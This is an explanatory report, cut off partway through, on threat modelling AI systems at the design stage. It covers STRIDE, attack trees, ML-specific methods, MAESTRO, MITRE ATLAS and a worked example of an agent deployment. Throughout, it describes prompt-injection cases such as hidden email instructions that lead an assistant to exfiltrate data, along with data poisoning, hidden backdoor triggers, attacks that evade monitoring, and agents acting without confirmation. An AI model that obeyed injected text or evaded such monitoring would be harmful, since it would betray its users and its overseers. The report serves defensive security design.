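# Threat Modelling AI Systems at the Design Stage, and Deriving Assessment Criteria from Reference Architectures

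## What is threat modelling, and why do it at the design stage?

Threat modelling means working out, before building a system, who or what could make it fail, how, and what to do about it. The resulting threat model lists the things in the system worth protecting, how they could be harmed, and the responses the designers chose. The practice developed in software security. *What is threat modeling?*, the Threat Modeling Manifesto written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing "representations of a system" for security and privacy concerns. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so threat modelling can start before any of the system is built.

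An asset is anything in the system worth protecting, such as a database, a password or a set of training data. A threat is something that could harm an asset. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of an interface that lets anyone connect and run commands without proving who they are. Some security specialists also use "threat" to mean the attacker. The term "threat source" avoids this confusion by referring only to the person, group, accident or component that could cause the harm.

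### Four questions and a small web service

Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, reduced threat modelling to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) lists them in order. The team first asks what it is working on, then what could go wrong, then how it will respond to those problems, and finally whether it did a good job.

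A simple example, adapted from a teaching example in *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), is a small web service with no AI in it. Salespeople upload their accounting files through a web page. A program on the server checks each sender against a staff list, adds up the sales and stores the totals in a database. Once a week it reads the totals back and sends managers a report.

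Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, and the sales service has one, the server. Data stores hold information (here, the staff list and the sales database). Interactors are people or outside systems that the designers don't control (here, the salespeople and the managers). Data flows are the arrows between these elements, and here there are five. For security work, the team adds trust boundaries, which are lines where data or commands pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. The most obvious one here runs between the server and everyone who connects to it.

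Drawing the diagram already reveals problems. In Hernan and colleagues' first diagram, data went into the sales database but nobody read it. Readers belong in the diagram because they could leak or misuse the data, even though the customer had not mentioned any and a designer might well have called them out of scope. The second version also dropped the details of the salespeople's software and showed them only as outside parties, because an attacker can contact the server with any software.

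To answer the second question, security people traditionally consider three properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can access the data. Integrity means that only appropriate people can change data and systems, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that the system is ready when someone needs it. STRIDE, a set of six prompts from Microsoft, covers the same concerns in more detail. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes STRIDE as taking the attacker's viewpoint.

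| Prompt | What the attacker does | Property at risk | Example in the sales service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else | Authentication | A rival's server poses as the company's and collects the files |
| Tampering | Changes something without permission | Integrity | A salesperson overwrites a file to hide a suspicious sale |
| Repudiation | Acts, then plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation | A salesperson sends in revised figures and denies having done so |
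| Information disclosure | Sees something off limits | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads a file on its way to the server |
| Denial of service | Degrades or blocks the service | Availability | An attacker knocks the server offline on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers nobody granted | Authorisation | A malformed file makes the server run the attacker's code |

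Hernan and colleagues apply all six prompts only to processes. They ask about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data stores and data flows, and about spoofing and repudiation for interactors. The sales service has one process, two stores, five flows and two interactors, which gives 31 combinations to consider. Most will be uninteresting, and they don't all deserve the same effort. A flow that crosses the internet is far more exposed than one between two programs inside the same trust boundary, assuming the designers have drawn that boundary in the right place.

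STRIDE produces a list of separate threats. An attack tree works the other way, starting from one harmful outcome and breaking it into the steps that would have to succeed for it to happen. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the example of a safe. At the top sits the attacker's goal, an open safe. Below it come four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Alternatives like these form an OR node. Steps that only work in combination form an AND node: to overhear the combination, a thief must listen in on a conversation and must also get the owner to say it. Once the analyst has put a cost on each of the bottom steps, the rest follows:

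- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack would rise by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker could switch to another route (presumably hiring thugs to make threats).

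For the third question, Shostack lists four possible responses to a threat: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Encrypting the uploads mitigates eavesdropping. Leaving any unused customer card numbers out of the accounting files eliminates the threat of their theft from this system. A small firm whose staff rarely changes might accept that the staff list is sometimes unavailable, and insurance can transfer part of the cost of a breach. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security control* a little more narrowly, as safeguards that protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable.

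The last question originally covered whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found any threats, and whether anyone had fixed them. Shostack now takes it to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. The wording in the Threat Modeling Manifesto is whether the job was "good enough", which Shostack finds useful for beginners but worse for the long term. Either way, the answer is partly a judgement. Hernan and colleagues conceded that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. They also conceded that analysing a system element by element can miss weaknesses in the whole. Each part may resist spoofing while the whole does not, because joining systems together often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A typical case is software meant for a private network that is later put on the internet.

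### How machine-learned systems live, and how people attack them

A machine-learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its life starts with data collection. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Developers then deploy the model, usually as part of a larger piece of software, and people use it. Eventually the owner retires the model and has to dispose of both it and the data. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers much the same stages, from design to end of life.

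Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt, complicate this a little because different organisations often handle different stages. When one company trains a general model and another builds a product on it, the product's designers inherit the first company's choices about training data.

Attacks on a model differ between training and use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), places poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker corrupts the data or the process from which the model learns. For example, some public training sets are little more than lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Evasion happens when the model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when a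 vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Privacy attacks reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. Model theft, called model extraction in the technical literature, usually means querying a model until the answers are enough to estimate its parameters or build a copy. An intruder who can read the stored weights can copy the model without querying it.

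In prompt injection, a language model receives text as data, for instance in a web page or an email, and follows it as an instruction. This can happen because data and instructions arrive through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which the attacker puts database commands into a program's input. They call the injection direct when it comes from the user, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a resource the model will later read.

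The classes overlap, and official bodies sort them differently. The NCSC principles classify prompt injection as a form of evasion, while Vassilev and colleagues give it its own heading. Both put model extraction under privacy attacks.

### What is still open on paper

At the design stage a team can still decide what the model may read, which tools it may use and where its output goes. In an example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a company lets an AI assistant read, write and send email and access private company data. An attacker sends the assistant a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant emails the data out.

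In an attack tree this would be an AND node, because the attack works only if the model reads mail from strangers, can reach the private data, follows the hidden instruction, and can send something to an outside address. All but the third are design decisions, which the team can change by erasing or rerouting an arrow on the diagram. The assistant could read mail only from colleagues, lose its access to the finance folder, or put its replies in a drafts folder for a person to check. Any one of these changes would block or at least narrow this route, though other routes may stay open.

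The same changes are harder to make after launch. Other software comes to rely on the first version's interfaces, file formats and log messages, and Shostack points out that the effort of altering them then cascades. Teams that find a problem late have fewer options and tend to argue about whose priority it is. Shostack bases his argument on an analogy with poured concrete rather than on measurements, so it is a reason to expect early work to save effort, but not evidence of how much.

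Choices about training data are harder still to reverse, because the data shapes the model's weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, removing the influence of some records exactly means retraining the model, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint; approximate methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes a sketch of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter. The sketch simplifies how Tay learned, as the blog acknowledges, but it makes it easy to see that there is no step for checking data quality between Twitter and the model.

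Prompt injection is probably the strongest reason to start early, because it cannot be completely fixed afterwards. SQL injection can be, because programmers can send commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the UK's NCSC argued that language models are "inherently confusable". It compared them to a confused deputy, a privileged component that a less privileged attacker induces to act on his behalf, but noted that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed. For language models, the agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and The Record quotes the same post as saying that the risk needs to be managed through "careful design, build, and operation". The agency adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The decision whether to use one therefore belongs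 at the very start of a project.

Teams can do threat modelling throughout a project, not only in one meeting at the beginning. The Manifesto recommends "early and frequent analysis", and Shostack uses "working on" rather than "building" in his first question to focus the team on the part it is changing now. Adding a tool to an existing assistant, for example, involves a small design stage, when the team can repeat the threat modelling for that change.

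### Red teaming, and the direction of a threat

Threat modelling is different from red teaming, though people often confuse them. Red teaming means testing a system or a plan by acting as an adversary. Red teaming a finished system requires both a system to attack and a threat model that identifies which attacks matter. CSET compares this to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope, but if it fears someone persuading an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files. The bank learns very little about its employees by testing the vault with lockpicks. Similarly, a tool that tests whether prompt injection can make an assistant leak data will not show whether the assistant might destroy company infrastructure while working for a well-meaning user.

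*Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, shows how a threat model can be used to plan tests. It covers a small image classifier that recognises huskies. Microsoft's threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats from the system diagram, a volume that engineers commonly complain about. The post then applies STRIDE to the main assets and gives each threat a status, such as mitigated, partially mitigated or accepted, and in most cases a "red team opportunity", meaning a test to run later. Under repudiation, an attacker changes the model file and denies it. This threat was marked "not mitigated", and the proposed test was to break in, retrain the model with a hidden backdoor and see whether anyone could prove who did it. Even threats marked "mitigated" got tests, since a control on paper may not work in practice. Starting from the architecture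 also lets a team choose where to look, which Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* contrasts with reacting to the "random" issues that penetration tests find.

Discussions of AI also mix up threats to a system with threats from it. The Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes the two. Prompt injection and model theft are threats to the system, whereas a phishing email that someone gets a model to write is a threat from it and harms the recipient. Threats from a system can also arise without an attacker, as in another of CSET's examples, where a chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who acts on it in court. Some attacks are threats both to and from the system. Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement" to the usual three attacker goals for generative AI, meaning getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model, for example to obtain output that harms other people.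 A threat model that lists only the owner's assets can miss the harm to those people.

### Reference architectures and assessment criteria

A threat model covers one system, whereas a reference architecture is a reusable description of the parts, connections and controls that a whole class of systems should have. The *Web Services Glossary* (2004) from W3C, the web standards body, defines it as the generalised architecture of several systems that share a domain. The US Department of Defense's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) gives it more authority, saying that it "guides and constrains" the designs derived from it and can be used to check proposed solutions against a proven pattern.

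The term covers documents of very different depth. Vassilev and colleagues give an example for companies that adopt language models. It includes a model, a library that coordinates the model's work, external data sources and external applications such as email. It marks where prompt injection enters but shows no controls. A designer could use it to start a data flow diagram, but an assessor would have nothing to check.

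An assessor checks a system against assessment criteria, which are statements that specified evidence can show to be met or unmet. For the sales service, a usable criterion against repudiation might be that for every sales record changed in the past 90 days, the log shows which account made the change and when, and that no salesperson's account can edit the log. "The service keeps good logs" is not a usable criterion because it doesn't specify the evidence. NIST similarly divides the controls in its catalogue into smaller "determination statements" for assessment. Under NIST's definition, a *security control assessment* establishes how far a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. If salespeople share a password, a log can meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the account name doesn't prove who made the change.

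## What changes when the system contains a machine-learned model?

The programmers of the sales service in the previous section wrote its rule for adding up sales in code, which a reviewer can read and an access control can protect. A malformed file might still crash the service or let an attacker take it over. Suppose the company now lets salespeople photograph their receipts, and a machine-learned model reads the totals. The data flow diagram gains a process and perhaps a data store. The STRIDE prompts apply to both, but a team that stops there will miss many threats.

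The model learned to read receipts from thousands of example pictures labelled with the correct totals, so anyone who can change the examples can change what the program does without touching its code. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that such a system learns what it does "directly from data", and they consider data the most important thing to secure in it. Yet the training data often doesn't appear on the diagram, because the model was trained months earlier, perhaps at another company.

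Microsoft tried to correct this in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which told security reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier. In one example, a company trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can poison the data at will, while the company's own training carries on as normal.

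Marshall and colleagues presented this as a new way of viewing trust boundaries. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) questioned why it was new, since accounting for outside data only requires keeping track of all the boundaries. This seems right, and teams can do it by drawing the training data as a data store and its suppliers as outside parties. The post also suggested that teams ask the review questions earlier, so that "how would you know?" about poisoned data becomes "how will you know?". The guidance from Marshall and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because it predates prompt injection.

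A language model makes the arrows on the diagram less reliable too. The model may follow data as instructions, so an arrow labelled "web page" may also carry commands.

Models also fail differently from ordinary software. An ordinary bug usually repeats: the same file crashes the server every time, and once somebody fixes the bug, it stays fixed. A receipt reader that gets 99.5% of totals right is working as intended, but the ten wrong totals in every 2,000 look just like the others and produce no error message. Marshall and colleagues also had a review question for this: how would you know if the outputs were wrong but nothing reported an error?

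### Planning for a jump in the error rate

Principle 1.2 of the NCSC's machine learning principles, "Model the threats to your system", starts from such failures. It sets designers four goals:

- know how the model should perform, and have a process for noticing and correcting its failures, whether or not an adversary caused them
- understand what an attack on the model would do to the rest of the system
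- have expertise in the whole system, not only in machine learning
- understand the wider consequences of a compromise, including damage to the organisation's reputation

The agency then asks designers to imagine that the model's error rate suddenly rises. The cause might be an attack, inputs unlike the training data, or drift, where real-world conditions gradually diverge from that data. It asks designers to work out how the errors would affect the system and how anyone would notice them, given that they "can't rely on the ML model" to detect the problem.

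Suppose the receipt reader processes 2,000 receipts a week and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A clerk rereads 100 of them, chosen at random, and raises the alarm if three or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, this happens in a little over 1% of weeks. If a new receipt format pushes the error rate up to 5%, the clerk will raise the alarm in nearly nine weeks out of ten, so the check is reasonably good at detecting a broad failure.

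The clerk's sample checks are poor at detecting fraud. A salesperson who has learned to print receipts that the model reads as larger amounts may need only five a week. Those five raise the overall error rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and the clerk has less than one chance in four of drawing even one of them. A fixed rule would do better, such as sending any claim above twice the salesperson's usual amount to a person. The NCSC recommends layers of controls like this outside the model, including if-then rules and decision trees. It also suggests documenting the model's inputs, outputs and limitations, as designers would for any other component.

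The team can use this approach without knowing the attack. They assume that the model is wrong and follow the consequences, which is sensible when new attacks keep appearing and defences have what the agency calls "significant limitations". But the approach doesn't produce a list of threats or show which parts of the training process need protection. The NCSC also says that its principles don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This gap matters for language-model agents because developers now commonly train them that way.

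### STRIDE-AI: from an asset to its threats

Several methods produce a list of threats, and they differ mainly in where the analyst begins. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* begins with the assets. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail, which security property that failure would break, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property.

The case study is a system for predicting equipment failures at Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to logger cards, which sign them cryptographically. The company's platform labels the readings (presumably recording whether the equipment later failed) and streams them to a separate platform, TOREADOR, which trains the model. This stream of labelled training data is one of the nine assets in the study.

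1. Failure modes. Labelled data fails when someone deletes enough items, adds enough spurious ones or changes enough labels. Any of these can move the line that the model draws between one class and another.
2. Properties. Mauri and Damiani's table for labelled data gives authenticity and integrity.
3. Threats. The corresponding STRIDE threats are spoofing and tampering.
4. Conditions. The analyst now sits down with the developers and draws a threat tree, which is much like an attack tree, for each threat. Spoofing means posing as one platform to the other, for example with a stolen password. Tampering has two branches: injecting data that never came from the company, and flipping the labels on data that did. The analyst can delete the injection branch, because the logger cards sign the readings. The label branch has to stay, because the company adds the labels after the cards have signed.
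5. Ranking. The analyst scores each threat for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, a scheme known as DREAD, and takes the average.

The scores were:

- spoofing = (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0
- tampering = (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4

Step 4 is the most valuable because the tree showed that the signatures, which seemed to protect the training data, cover the readings but not their labels. Mauri and Damiani leave the choice of controls outside their paper, but an obvious one is to sign each reading again together with its label. This would not stop a dishonest labeller from assigning false labels.

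The ranking is much weaker. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD scores can be inconsistent because they are subjective, and use them only for a quick preliminary assessment. If one rater lowered the damage score for tampering from 7 to 5, the two threats would tie.

The tables can also miss threats. Mauri and Damiani list a known attack on labelled data that adds random samples until no model trained on the set can make a meaningful prediction. They describe it as an attack on availability, but don't include availability among the properties they assign to labelled data. A team that copied the table would therefore miss denial of service for this asset, which it would probably have found by thinking about the failure modes.

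The amount of tampering needed to cause a failure depends on the asset. A few wrong labels among thousands may have little effect. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, is more fragile. According to Mauri and Damiani, changing even a single item may be enough to end training early.

Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, object to a later version of the method on more practical grounds. They find its diagrams non-standard and cannot see how the threats follow from them. They also consider failure mode analysis, which comes from safety engineering, difficult for IT and security staff.

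### Starting from attacks, or from the parts of the system

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, in *ADMIn*, argue that working from assets suits developers and vendors better than the organisations that buy AI software. Their own method, also called ADMIn, starts instead from a ready-made list of attacks, which they took from the research literature and sorted by target:

- Attacks on data steal the training data, reveal facts about it, or poison it.
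- Attacks on the model corrupt its logic, copy it, or work out the rules it enforces by querying it repeatedly.
- Attacks on inputs include prompt injection, evasion, denial of service, and interception of what goes into or comes out of the model.

The analyst starts with a standard diagram of how people develop AI software, from gathering requirements to running the product. The analyst deletes the steps that the project doesn't use, adds any that are missing, and then lists the attacks that apply to each step. Sorting the attacks by STRIDE category is optional.

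Kumar and colleagues tried this with the developers of two products. One was an app that identifies New Zealand's animals and plants from photos. Its code and data were already public, so there was nothing to steal, but an attacker could still poison the repositories that supplied its training pictures. The other was software that finds potholes in images of roads. Its private training data was stored in the cloud, where an intruder could steal it. Its developers dismissed interception because they trusted their cloud provider, and denial of service because only known clients could use the software. Those judgements may be fair, but they are assumptions about other people's behaviour, and the threat model should record them as assumptions.

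Deleting elements from the diagram is risky because it can hide missing safeguards. The standard diagram includes a process for evaluating the model after deployment. Neither product had one, so the analysts removed it from both diagrams. Neither team was checking for the rise in errors that the NCSC worries about, but because of the deletion, this was not recorded as a finding. A team using ADMIn should probably treat every deleted safeguard as a threat to discuss.

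McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning also begin with a generic system, but they group risks by part rather than attacks by development step. They list 78 risks across nine parts: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model) and outputs. To use the analysis, a team matches its own system to the nine parts and reads the risks for each.

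Many of these risks need no attacker. If somebody trains a cat-and-dog classifier on high-resolution stock photos of dogs and low-quality snapshots of cats, and includes the camera's metadata, the model will probably learn to recognise the metadata. If a system's outputs later return as training data, they can distort what it learns. McGraw and colleagues say this is rumoured to have happened to Google Translate. Their list of the top ten risks starts with adversarial examples and data poisoning, but also includes overfitting (memorising the training data rather than learning from it) and results that nobody can reproduce. They argue that a fragile system cannot be secure, and that attackers can also exploit honest mistakes.

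The institute itself calls the list "somewhat dauntingly large", but designers can quickly rule out some entries. For example, the entries about online learning don't apply to a receipt reader that stops learning once it is in use. The institute later published a separate analysis of large language models, which lists 81 risks. McGraw singles out 23 of them as risks of the "black box" foundation model, the general model on which others build products. A company that buys access to such a model can't inspect or redesign it, so for these risks its design choices are mostly which model to use and how much to trust it.

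### Seven layers for an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions, usually through software tools. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposes MAESTRO, a threat modelling method for agents. It divides the system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each, about fifty in total.

| Layer | What it contains | A threat from Huang's list |
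|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | An attacker plants malicious data in the retrieval pipeline |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building the agent | A software library arrives with malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, cloud services and containers | An intruder moves from one server to the next |
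| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker feeds false data to the monitoring |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including AI security tools | An attacker evades or takes over a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

The analyst splits the system into these layers, adapts each list of threats to the system, and looks for threats that cross layers. The analyst then rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans the responses, and monitors the result. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies the layers to a prototype agent for monitoring computer networks.

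The layering's main addition is the cross-layer step. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs the agent (layer 4) and puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The next model update learns from this data, which corrupts the foundation model (layer 1). Separate teams often look after servers, data and models, and each might see only a minor problem. Layer 5 is also useful because it treats monitoring as an asset that somebody might attack. For example, an attacker who can corrupt the clerk's sample of receipts can avoid detection by the clerk.

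Huang gives little help with finding the cross-layer routes, though. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and Huang only says to analyse how the layers interact. The seven lists also have surprising gaps. None mentions prompt injection by name, though it appears later under a type of conversational agent. Huang criticises older methods for ignoring agents that secretly collude, but the lists omit collusion too.

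The layers have already changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten. *AI Agents* (2026), the Alliance's companion paper, groups them into three domains. The first three layers cover infrastructure and the system's intelligence and knowledge, the next four cover the agent's ability to act and the environment it acts in, and the last three cover governance and accountability.

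A team with a seven-layer threat model does not need to redo it, because the threats haven't changed. But the team should record which version it used, because "a layer 4 threat" may now mean something else.

### Where the lists of attacks come from

All these methods depend on knowing what attacks exist. Analysts can look them up in public catalogues, which organise the same material in different ways.

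MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how adversaries attack AI systems. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining initial access, and techniques for achieving them, along with mitigations and case studies. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends it to software teams as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling, because teams without one tend to overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

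ATLAS gained 18 techniques in about two months in 2025, so a team that records "checked against ATLAS" should add the version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. By November, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which also mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026.

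Some techniques in the catalogue have not hurt anyone, and since version 5.0.0 MITRE has graded each one by the evidence for its use. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with limited time can use these grades to decide what to look at first, but the design of a system that will run for years should probably account for feasible techniques too.

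The catalogue can also show where a single control would block several attacks. MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on by mapping the incidents to ATLAS techniques and drawing the order of the attackers' steps. In an attack tree, a chokepoint would be a step that appears in many branches.

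NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is organised by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goal. It is better for learning how an attack works than for following an intruder step by step. The NCSC principles still link to the 2023 edition, which the 2025 edition replaced.

OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes top-ten lists. The 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", meaning that the designers gave the model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory. These lists are short enough to read aloud in a design meeting, but they are easy to mistake for complete threat models and are not based on the specific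 system being designed.

### Does STRIDE need replacing for agents?

Huang thinks STRIDE is a reasonable starting point for agents but needs "significant augmentation", because it doesn't cover data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. The security firm Bishop Fox writes that STRIDE "breaks down" for agents, because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and may be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially malicious outsider to another.

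The choice of symbol matters. Jaal and Bahsi point to an earlier study that drew the AI model as an outside party. Under the usual rules, the analyst then asks only about spoofing and repudiation, not whether someone could tamper with the model or steal it. Drawing the agent as a process avoids this problem, because a process gets all six prompts. Bishop Fox's point about trust is harder to draw, but trust boundaries run between pairs of components, so an agent can be on the trusted side of one boundary and the untrusted side of another.

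Jaal and Bahsi give the reply some practical support. They applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They drew data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring as processes, and the stored model as a data store. The STRIDE prompts produced 18 threats to the machine-learning parts, of which eight were attacks on machine learning and ten were conventional. Keeping both kinds in one diagram is useful because a conventional break-in often makes an attack on machine learning possible. Four experts from the researchers' own networks agreed that the threats were relevant but suggested others, including insiders and backdoors, so the list was incomplete. The healthcare system also contained no agent, which limits how much we can conclude from it here.

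The right-hand column below gives possible new prompts for each category. The middle column gives Mauri and Damiani's definitions of the properties for a machine-learned model.

| STRIDE category | Property, for a model | A prompt for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The output verifiably came from this model | Can text in a document pass for an instruction from the user? |
| Tampering | No unauthorised outsider can change or add to the information that the model uses or generates | Who can alter the training data, the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves? |
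| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated an output | Do the logs show which input led to which action? |
| Information disclosure | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Can a stranger's text make the agent send out private data? |
| Denial of service | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Can an input make the agent useless, or very expensive, while it stays online? |
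| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can present inputs and receive outputs | Can someone without permissions get the agent to use its own? |

The last row shows why the older definitions aren't enough for agents. An agent that reads web pages takes input from strangers by design, so the rule that only authorised parties can present inputs no longer holds. The team can still control what those inputs can make the agent do.

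Specialists disagree about which category an attack belongs to. Kumar and colleagues classify evasion as spoofing. Jaal and Bahsi found it under tampering, because the attacker changes the query on its way to the model. Marshall and colleagues compared targeted evasion to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. All three views are defensible, and the label makes little difference once the threat is on the list.

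Finding an attack is harder than classifying it under STRIDE. Almost any attack fits one of the six headings once somebody has described it, but the headings would not necessarily have led anyone to it. The Shostack + Friends Blog, which is not hostile to STRIDE, did not expect analysts using it to find attacks based on small changes to an input unless they had special training. It left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to build a new model for them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) similarly describes traditional security models as essential but unable to capture fully the attack paths that AI introduces.

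For attacks, then, the case for replacing STRIDE looks weak. Huang's lists include denial of service in four layers, which a team could also find by applying STRIDE's denial-of-service prompt to each layer. A team using STRIDE with prompts like those above and a current catalogue should find most of what it would find within a layer using MAESTRO. A later section covers the comparative tests needed to check this in practice.

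The objection is stronger for failures that nobody intends. Every STRIDE category describes something an attacker does, so rewording the six prompts won't lead a team to ask about drift, a training set full of stock photos, or two agents that compete for the same resource and cause harm that neither owner wanted. The team needs another question alongside STRIDE, and can take most of it from the NCSC's scenario: what happens if the model is wrong much more often than usual, with no attack and no sign that anything has changed?

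## How is a threat model of an AI agent built, step by step?

A threat model of an agent should cover mistakes as well as attacks, and it should lead to decisions about a specific system. MATRA, a method that Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to do both. It adapts NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a general method for ranking risks to information systems. The analyst describes the system, rates the potential harm to each asset, draws attack trees, and scores the risks. Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to an invented but realistic deployment of OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose incidents MITRE investigated.

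### The booking company and its agent

A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw as an assistant on a workstation. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, for example to look up the latest sign-ups. The agent also reads customers' support emails and answers them on the developer's behalf. It can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), browse the web, edit files, send messages and keep a long-term memory. Through the shell it can query the company's production database, which holds the live bookings and invoices.

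The first stage produces a data flow diagram and a list of assets. In the diagram, a central process called the gateway sits between the messaging channels, the language model provider and the agent's tools. The diagram also shows that the agent shares the database with the booking website, the reporting dashboard and the program that processes payments, so anything the agent does to the database affects paying customers.

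The shell and file tools can run in a sandbox, a closed container that limits what they can reach. The messaging and browsing tools run outside it. This deployment has no sandbox, which is OpenClaw's default, according to its documentation.

Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets:

- the credentials that let the agent use outside services
- the messaging accounts
- the workspace files, which include the product's source code and a file with the database password
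- the conversation history and long-term memory
- the agent application itself, including its security settings
- the production database
- the platform's end users

The list includes users because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could ask them for their passwords.

### Rating the harm first

In the second stage, the analyst asks how much it would harm the business if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This doesn't require knowing how an attack would work, so a developer who has never heard of prompt injection can still say what a day without bookings would cost.

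The answer can depend on who or what causes the harm, so the analyst also picks threat sources from NIST's list. Van hamme and colleagues chose four:

- A malicious customer has low capability but can simply write to the support address. They consider this the most realistic attacker.
- A competitor has moderate capability and wants the customer database or the source code.
- An opportunistic outsider, with low to moderate capability, plants instructions in web pages that the agent may visit.
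- An accident has no attacker behind it. The agent acts without asking for confirmation, so a mistake by the model can do damage on its own. (A later section considers the model as a threat source more generally.)

They leave out any pairing of source and harm where the source has no credible motive or no way in. Nine impact scenarios remain, including these six:

| Scenario | Asset | Property lost | Impact |
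|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and booking records stolen | Database | Confidentiality | High |
| Booking or invoice records corrupted | Database | Integrity | High |
| Bookings and payments disrupted by heavy queries | Database | Availability | High |
| Security controls weakened by a settings change | Agent application | Integrity | High |
| Customers tricked by messages from the agent | End users | Confidentiality and integrity | High |
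| Long-term memory poisoned | Memory | Integrity | Moderate |

The other three (stolen credentials, leaked source code and unauthorised messages) are also rated High for impact. Because eight of the nine scenarios share that rating, the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood, which is much harder to judge.

### Drawing the attack trees

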